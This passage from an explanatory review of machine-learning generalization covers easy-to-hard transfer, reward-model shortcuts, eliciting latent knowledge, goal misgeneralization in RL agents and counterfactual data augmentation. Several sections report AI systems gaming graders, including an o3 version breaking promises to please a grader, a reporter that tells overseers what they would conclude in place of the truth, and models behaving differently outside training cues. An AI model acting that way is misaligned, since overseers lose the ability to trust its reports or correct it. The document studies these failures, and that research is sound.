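For comparison, they trained Qwen models only on small problems, with at most 14 steps and dependencies in total. This improved performance on larger problems in the same form for every training method except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. Transfer between forms was often close to zero or negative. They measure difficulty by problem size, and a larger problem needs the same procedure applied more times. These results agree with the more optimistic studies about one kind of difficulty, but don't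 show that a student can recognize when a different procedure is needed.

When a small model trained on graphs received a problem in ordinary language, it added up the times of all the steps, which gives 27 minutes for the pasta. The rule is correct only when no steps can overlap, so a teacher that labelled only such problems could not tell it apart from the right procedure.

The models could learn to transfer with further training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that trained first on graphs and then on ordinary language solved 78.2% of the ordinary-language problems. The same amount of training on ordinary language alone gave 69.8%, and reversing the order of the two forms gave 43.1%. Reliable transfer required labels in the new form, and a teacher that abstains on that form cannot supply them.

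### What reward models extended to harder instructions

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) examined how reward models generalize from instructions that people can judge to ones they cannot. A reward model here chooses which of two responses follows an instruction better, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets, reasoning that success across many known gaps between training and test data would make success across an unknown one more likely.

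The results were encouraging at first. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on easy visual-pattern puzzles, presumably in text form, was right on 75% of much harder ones. The same model trained to judge answers to Python programming instructions was right on 84% of questions about American history.

Other test sets checked which rule the models had learned. One instruction was to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, even though using capitals would earn the model $100. Reward models often failed on clear instructions like this, which offered a reward for the wrong answer.

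Clymer and colleagues found that the reward models typically preferred responses to which a language model assigns high probability. Good answers to programming and history questions tend to be more probable than bad ones, so this preference partly explains the transfer between such different subjects. The preference also leads to mistakes when the instruction asks for a less probable response. On ordinary examples, a preference for internet-like text agreed with instruction-following, and the reward models extended that preference to these cases.

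They also tested methods that read the models' internal representations, as the unsupervised probes in the previous section do. Several did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the 15 most difficult pairs of datasets, but their accuracy was still close to chance or worse on six of those pairs. The models are now old, so we can infer little about current models from the exact failure rates. But good accuracy on a distant subject is still weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule, as the shortcuts in Wen and colleagues' study also showed.

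### Simple questions asked several ways

Current models rarely fail a simple question on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal's *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026).

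The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model was right consistently, across repeated attempts and variations, these five models averaged 85.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. Among 12 representative models, the lowest consistent score was 18.6%, but all 12 solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success was enough. So the models nearly always had some ability to do the task.

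A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. This explains part of the drop, so the gap between single-try accuracy and consistency is not in itself evidence that variations mislead models. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately chose an unfavourable sample, keeping only original questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had answered wrongly at least once.

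Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Models therefore failed this test more often by misreading a picture than by repeating the answer to a familiar puzzle. The altered riddles test more directly whether models repeat familiar answers, but models attempted them without extended reasoning, so the best current models could do considerably better on altered text puzzles when they reason at length.

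### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would conclude

All of these tests need someone who knows the right answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, considered what a student might learn if its labels come from people who can be fooled. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

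People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering with the camera is obvious. They hope that it will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI does something they don't understand. Two rules fit the easy cases:

- The direct translator finds what the prediction model represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

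Suppose a robber replaces the camera's picture with a recording of the diamond. The prediction model must represent the tampering to predict the picture correctly, so the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, because a person watching the video would think so.

Easy cases cannot separate the human simulator from the direct translator, because a case is easy when a person reaches the right conclusion, and both rules then give the same answer. As in the earlier argument about two labellings, adding more easy cases does not help. If people mislabel 2% of the training cases, training also favours the wrong rule, because the human simulator matches every label while the direct translator disagrees with 2% of them.

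This does not show that a student will learn to imitate people. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that the reporter would learn to translate, since the prediction model already represents what happened. Which rule the reporter learns could depend on which is simpler. Translation may be harder the more the model's way of representing things like diamonds and cameras differs from people's.

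A developer could try to make training favour direct translation. If two situations look identical on camera, a human simulator gives the same answer to both, whereas a direct translator may not. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for answers that vary more or that respond more to the prediction model's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter whose answers vary but are no more truthful, because it uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with what people can see, then describes that situation.

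The easy-to-hard experiments provide limited evidence about this problem. In the study by Hase and colleagues, a model that imitated a third-grader would have failed the university questions, so the models had not learned to imitate the people for whom the easy questions were written. But all the hard questions had reliable human labels too, so a model that reports the truth would get the same score as one that reports what an expert would conclude.

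### Telling the causes apart

A student that answers 2/3 for the forgetful host may be unable to do the calculation, may be able to do it but go by the puzzle's appearance instead, or may have learned from a teacher that gave such puzzles the wrong label. The remedy for the first is a more capable student, for the second, training that corrects which puzzles the student treats as similar, and for the third, better labels.

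An experimenter who knows the true answers could start by disguising the puzzle. In one version, with no mention of doors, goats or a game show, a shop assistant opens one of two remaining boxes at random and finds it empty. If the student solves this version but answers 2/3 when the same problem involves a game-show host, it has the ability and the familiar appearance is misleading it. The experimenter should use several wordings of each version. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) applies a similar method to six benchmarks, typically with seven to ten wordings per question, and sorts questions by whether a model answers them correctly in every wording, some or none.

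The next step is to train copies of the same student on different labels. The table gives the expected results if only one cause is present.

| Cause | True labels replace the teacher's on easy cases | True labels added for some hard cases | Likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Errors remain | Errors remain | Varied, including on disguised puzzles |
| Wrong similarity | Errors remain | Errors fall | The stock answer, on familiar-looking puzzles |
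| Wrong label | Errors fall | Errors fall if the true labels outweigh the wrong ones | The answer the teacher gives |

Wrong answers can be informative. Lin and colleagues print one solution to a planning problem in which the model correctly identifies both chains of steps but adds up the times as 55 minutes 30 seconds. The correct total is 37 minutes 35 seconds, and even adding every step would have given only 37 minutes 55 seconds, so the model found the right procedure but failed at the arithmetic.

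GENIES uses a measure called elicitation to separate ability from generalization. It divides a model's accuracy on the hard set after training on the easy set by the best accuracy the same model reaches after training on the hard set. If these are 60% and 90%, elicitation is 0.67, so the model could do much better than it does. If they are 60% and 62%, elicitation is 0.97, and the main limit is ability. The scale can be misleading, because random guessing between two possible answers gives an elicitation of 0.56 when the best accuracy is 90%.

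Training on hard cases can also teach a model a new ability instead of bringing out one it already had. Clymer and colleagues found evidence of this on some simple algorithmic tasks, and they used no more than 650 hard examples to limit the effect. If the model does learn the ability from this training, the experimenter will mistake its earlier lack of ability for a wrong similarity. The disguised puzzle avoids this problem because it tests the student without further training.

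## Agents that pursue the wrong goal

An agent chooses a series of actions. It usually learns by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher reward. An agent can earn the same reward in training by pursuing any of several goals, just as several rules can fit the same labels. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns the wrong goal and competently pursues it in new situations.

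### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The agents' only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

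They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout training, but it did not distinguish getting the coin from getting to the end, because both always earned the same amount.

An agent that ignores coins will still touch some by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible, and found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often when it was visible. But Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agent scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin.

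"Go right" and "go to the wall" also fit the training levels equally well. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same training.

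Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images broke the usual pattern, but the classifier did badly on its worst group. The difference may be that a classifier can memorize a few hundred exceptions, while an agent that plays many different levels has to learn a rule for them.

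The amount of variation needed for agents to learn the intended goal also differs between tasks. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put the reward, a piece of cheese, in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. But in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

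An agent can also pursue the wrong goal because it was a means to the right one in training. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although they needed only half of them.

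### A bad guide and a needless question

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce this failure, but Shah and colleagues describe a case where it arose unintentionally. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner.

The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count this as a capability failure because the agent no longer did anything coherent.

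They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, but that its behaviour fits a different goal. It doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to have learned by RL.

Their language-model example involves no RL. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?", even though its instructions were to answer once it knew all the values. Its behaviour fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then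 answer".

### How far the comparison with labels goes

These failures closely resemble label extension along the wrong similarity. Training situations correspond to covered inputs, and new situations to uncovered ones. The learned goal acts as the similarity because it determines which outcomes the agent treats as equivalent. For example, an agent that has learned to go right treats reaching the end of a level as the same success with or without a coin.

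The argument about two labellings also applies to two goals that always earn the same reward in training. If an agent has learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin, tests on new levels with the coin in its usual place won't reveal the mistake, because the agent is competent enough to pass them.

The comparison fails because a reward only rates what the agent did, whereas a label gives the right answer for an input. An agent therefore learns little about actions it never tries. The rewards in these experiments were also correct, unlike many pseudolabels. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want, and notes that both can happen at once.

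It can be difficult to tell whether a model generalized wrongly from its training or was rewarded for the bad behavior. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and extended this to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice.

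An agent's actions also affect the inputs it receives later, whereas a classifier's answer about one review doesn't affect which review comes next. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around them. In episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters, which put them in a situation that training hadn't covered. They then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples.

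Continued training doesn't necessarily prevent the damage. Another agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. It trained continuously, with no separate test phase. As its chopping improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the game and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and no later feedback could help.

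Finally, a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than a classifier that uses the wrong feature. The agent with the bad guide did worse than a random agent because it was good at following. The classifier is also consistently wrong, but people or other software decide what to do with its answers.

### Predicting an agent's goal from its training

The argument about equal rewards doesn't predict which goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from the agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others trained on one goal and then another. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object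 it reached first.

They used these choices to give every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although the agents had never had to choose between most of these objects in training.

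To measure a feature's salience, Brown and Young took the agents whose training goal had that feature and averaged the scores of all objects that shared it. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least.

This ranking doesn't always hold. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it usually chose by colour. The objects and environments were different, and salience may depend on both.

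The predictive model describes each object by a vector φ that marks its colour and shape. The object's value to the agent is

v(φ) = φ · Sw

where w holds ten numbers that change during training, and the matrix S is the same for all agents. The probability that the agent goes for a lone object instead of reaching nothing is 1/(1 + exp(−v)). Simulated training on a goal g changes w until the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is a fitted constant. If no other object is present during training, the value of any object a then changes by

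(1/τ − v(g)) × k(a, g)/k(g, g), where k(a, g) = a · SSᵀg

The function k is a learned similarity in the sense used for students and teachers. It measures how far training on one object carries over to another. Brown and Young estimated S from the agents' choices, and their published values allow a worked example. The table assumes that every object starts at zero and that training runs to completion. Values are scaled so that a goal reaches 1 when training on it ends.

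| Training | Red diamond | Red cross | Blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| Red cross | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.51 |

After training on a red cross alone, the simulated agent values a blue cross more than twice as much as a red diamond. If it trains on a red diamond first, it already values a red cross at 0.42 because of its colour, so it has less left to learn and comes to value the cross shape less. In both two-stage cases, it values its old goal slightly more than its current one.

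The real agents showed the same general effects. Values learned in the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the value of that feature, and the second goal's new feature gained much less value than it would have otherwise. The order of the stages could therefore change what an agent preferred.

The predictive model identified the favoured object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on whether the calculation included episodes where the agent reached neither object. Its average error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier training mattered. A version given both goals but not their order had an error of 0.153, so order explained little of the overall variation.

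Here too, the measure of salience is not independent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In a better test, a model fitted only to agents with one stage of training predicted the choices of agents with two, with an error of 0.185, against 0.378 for guessing. A developer would still need to observe some agents outside their training situations to estimate S. All the experiments used small networks in one kind of maze, with one training run per combination, and Brown and Young have not yet tested the method on language models.

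### Cues that mark the training distribution

A model may also learn to recognize training situations and behave differently elsewhere. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, from ICLR 2026, demonstrates this with a language model that first learned from examples to approximate a mixture of policies that depend on cues in the input. RL then made the model express whichever policies earned the most reward on the training data, without necessarily improving the policies themselves.

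In one experiment, the same questions appeared with one of two formatting tags. RL on questions with either tag reduced performance on questions with the other to zero, although the task was identical.

This is worse than an ordinary failure to generalize because training on the covered inputs destroyed an ability the model already had on the uncovered ones. A similar failure could occur under weak supervision if the student can detect whether the teacher would abstain. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that ordinary training produces it, because the researchers built the mixture deliberately and acknowledge that it may not closely resemble natural failures.

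### Models that side with the grader

Large language models increasingly learn by RL from a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. The goals "do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" earn the same reward whenever the grader is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two goals by changing what a model believes about its grader.

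The researchers trained two copies of a model on made-up documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize it as a test.

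They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

This gap is more informative than the rates themselves, because both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty caused this drop. They also tested harmless preferences about coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to follow the grader over other authorities rose during the run. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers,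 so the increase is unlikely to come from a growing tendency to believe documents in general.

The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after RL on automatically checkable tasks. The result suggests that RL against a grader is not enough by itself to produce the effect, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

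### When more varied training doesn't help

In CoinRun, training on a few levels with the coin away from the end helped because going to the end of those levels earned nothing. This may not work for a model that follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model earns a high reward in any training situation where it correctly predicts the grader's preferences, however varied the situations are. The human simulator poses the same difficulty because it matches every label that people give.

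Varied training could even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to argue that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety in training makes reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

To see why, suppose that training makes 1,000 updates, divided equally among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced by 100 updates if there are ten environments, but by only ten if there are 100. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced by all 1,000 in both cases, provided that what the model learns in one environment transfers to the others. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common during RL, which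 could help researchers test arguments of this kind.

The toy model is consistent with the CoinRun result. In the model, "go to the end" works only in one kind of level, so varied levels discourage it, while "get the coin" works in all of them. Variety favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't favour one general strategy over another that earns the same reward.

A trait can also spread without contributing to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a simple policy in which one hidden variable determined the reward and a separate trait was correlated with it. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Its frequency could not change if none of the available actions displayed it. A classifier starts to learn genre in much the same way.

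Evidence on whether alignment training carries over to new situations is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits, as we would expect if the model learned something specific to the test. By contrast, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., OpenAI, 2026) found that RL on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits led to improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the training domains, and that these improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

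The scenarios may have been broad enough to teach a general trait. But a model that seeks reward could also do well on such benchmarks if it can work out what they reward, so better scores don't show which goal it has learned. Højmark and colleagues' method could help, because it tests how behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about the grader.

### A distinct problem or a familiar one

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category with its own causes and dangers. They say that in RL, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding what earns reward, whereas classifiers have no such clean division.

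They propose a formal test based on this distinction, comparing how probable an agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed policy without one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but the path looks goal-directed. In a small grid world, one policy kept heading for where the goal had been in training, and the test gave a probability above 99.9% that it was goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation requires assumptions about which goals are plausible, and it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

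Another view is that these agents have simply learned shortcuts. Langosco and colleagues themselves say the CoinRun and maze agents failed because several rules fit the training data and the learner favoured the wrong one. Shah and colleagues also count an image classifier's reliance on spurious correlations as goal misgeneralization. On their account, a skin-cancer classifier that responds to rulers in photographs has the goal of detecting rulers. If so, goal misgeneralization doesn't depend on actions or rewards, and it is hard to see what the word "goal" adds.

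The evidence on causes favours this view. Salience and the effects of early training in Brown and Young's agents have close parallels in classifiers, and simplicity bias could affect both. Even reward-seeking has a counterpart in a student that learns to predict its teacher's mistakes. The case for a separate category is stronger for consequences and testing. An agent can cause harm over many steps and create situations that nobody tested, so a developer needs to examine whole sequences of actions as well as single answers.

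Neither view addresses how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues note that many of their examples were built to show goal misgeneralization, and so reveal little about how often it occurs. They found two examples they had not designed, the agent with the bad guide and InstructGPT. Only the first is a clear case, because InstructGPT's raters may have rewarded the harmful advice.

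## Counterfactual examples as a correction

In CoinRun, a few training levels with the coin placed away from the end were enough to separate reaching the coin from reaching the end. A developer can separate two features of a text in the same way by editing it. A counterfactual example is an input edited as little as possible to change one feature, then given the correct label for the edited version. Counterfactual data augmentation adds these examples to the training data. This corrects the learned similarity directly, because the student must learn whether to treat each original and its edited version alike or differently.

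### Two edits of one review

| Version | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | An incredible action film. The audience applauded. | Positive |
| Opinion edited | A horrible action film. The audience walked out. | Negative |
| Genre edited | An incredible romantic comedy. The audience applauded. | Positive |

Editing the opinion changes the core feature, so the label flips. Editing the genre changes only the spurious feature, so the label stays.

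A simple classifier might represent a review with two numbers. Opinion is +1 if favourable and −1 if hostile, and genre is +1 for an action film and −1 for a romantic comedy. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Training starts with both weights at zero and reduces the squared difference between the score and the label, which is also +1 or −1. The original review has +1 for both features and for its label, so training raises the two weights equally until each is 0.5 and the score is 1.

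The classifier then gives both edited versions a score of zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error (the label minus the score) times the feature's value:

- For the opinion edit, the error is −1. Opinion is −1, so its weight rises, and genre is +1, so its weight falls.
- For the genre edit, the error is +1. Opinion is +1, so its weight rises, and genre is −1, so its weight falls.

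Either edit, used with the original, therefore leads to a weight of 1 on opinion and 0 on genre.

The two kinds of edit can have different effects when there are more features. Suppose the classifier represents opinion by two features, the reviewer's wording and the audience's reaction. An editor might change only "incredible" to "horrible", leave the applause in place, and label the result negative.

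| Training examples | Weight on wording | Weight on reaction | Weight on genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Original and wording edit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original and edit of both wording and reaction | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Original and genre edit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The wording edit removes the weight on genre, but it also removes the weight on the audience's reaction, which is real evidence of opinion. The genre edit avoids this but corrects only genre. If favourable reviews also tended to be long, the genre edit wouldn't remove the weight on length, while the wording edit would, even if no one had noticed the problem. Core and spurious edits therefore each require a complete list of the features they change.

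### Edited film reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced human edits for this purpose in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). They paid online workers to revise IMDb film reviews so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. The workers produced 2,440 revised reviews, with 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. A revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

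The table gives accuracy on original and revised test reviews for a linear classifier that uses word counts (a support vector machine) and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
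| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. Adding the revised reviews to its training data recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding the same number of originals barely helped. When trained only on originals, BERT lost much less accuracy on revised reviews, perhaps because of its pretraining. Both models did slightly worse on original reviews when the added training reviews were revised ones rather than more originals.

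The linear classifier had treated "romantic" as evidence of a positive review and "horror" as evidence of a negative one. The editors had no reason to change these words, so each word appeared about equally often with both labels in the combined data and stopped being predictive.

BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, so some of the improvement on revised reviews may come from learning the editors' style. Tests on other collections avoid this problem. With the same number of training reviews, including revised reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter messages and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

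### When edits cover only some core features

Joshi and He (2021) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that real edits often resemble the hurried wording edit. Their example comes from natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. If a woman's two children are eating pizza, an editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on such pairs may learn to rely only on verbs and miss the contradiction when "two children" becomes "three children".

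Their theory uses a linear classifier with noisy core and spurious features of equal strength. Without edits, the classifier puts a weight of 1/3 on each. When the edits change every core feature, the weights become 1/2 on the core features and 0 on the spurious ones, which is ideal. When the edits change only some of the core features, the classifier ignores the remaining core features as well as the spurious ones.

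Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the ideal classifier's output, on test data where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. This error is 1/6 without edits. They conclude that incomplete edits make it worse whenever a is below about 0.77. However, the proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited core features, which exists because both depend on the label. With that correlation included, the error after incomplete edits is

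(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

This is above 1/6 only when a is below one half. For example, the error is 0.30 if the edits cover a quarter of the core signal and 0.07 if they cover three quarters. Incomplete edits can therefore still do harm, but over a narrower range than the paper states.

To test the idea, Joshi and He sorted human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each edited training set had 700 original examples and 700 edited ones, and the baseline set had a similar number of examples, all unedited. They then measured accuracy on different types of edit.

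| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on examples with replaced or inserted words improved performance on the same type of edit but hurt it on other types. Training on examples with replaced phrases, a broader category of edit, transferred better.

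Edits can also strengthen a spurious feature. Sentences with a negation word were usually contradictions in the original data, and even more often in the edited data. On sentences where this pattern fails, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edits and 63.3% after training on unedited examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edits for this task helped no more than a similar amount of unedited data, and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

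A difference between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gains on film reviews. Changing one word can reverse the relation between two short sentences, but reversing a whole review coherently usually requires changing several expressions of opinion. Edits to reviews may therefore cover more of the core signal.

One answer to the objection is to make the edits more varied. Joshi and He found that including more types of edit, with the number of examples fixed, raised accuracy on a different dataset. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write edits that changed more of each text. These sometimes worked better than human edits for sentiment classification.

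Another answer is to use a smaller proportion of edited examples. Joshi and He found that when edited examples made up only a tenth of a 7,000-example training set, most of the harm disappeared, but so did much of the benefit. Ordinary examples contain many core features, which keeps the model from relying only on the features that were edited. Under weak supervision, however, the ordinary examples contain only what the teacher covers.

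### Reward models that favour length and format

If the preferred answers in training pairs tend to be longer or contain more lists, a reward model can learn to score length or format instead of quality.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested preference models on answers that a language model had rewritten to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The preference models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of comparisons. To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs where neither answer had a given feature and added the feature to the rejected answer. They kept the original preference, so the model learned to rank the worse answer lower even when it had more jargon.

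This lowered the average disagreement to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Features that look superficial, such as lists, can be part of what people want. The uncorrected models had rewarded lists about as much as people did, so training against lists made the models less accurate.

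Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid listing spurious features. Their method, Crome, mainly edits core ones:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, names the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred answer.
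3. The method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. It keeps the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

The ties deal with unintended changes. A clearer answer may also be longer, so a reward model could learn from the second step to reward length. When the two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is useful, so labeling them a tie trains the model not to reward the extra length. If d is the difference between the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, the loss for a tie is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], which is lowest when d is zero.

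The table gives RewardBench accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that compares two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Training method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, Crome's average gain over RRM was only 1.1 points, and its accuracy on difficult chat was 3.1 points lower. On reWordBench, which paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant material, the Gemma model did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. When Srivastava and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of several answers, the answers picked with Crome included fewer harmful ones on WildGuardTest, a safety test, and more correct ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

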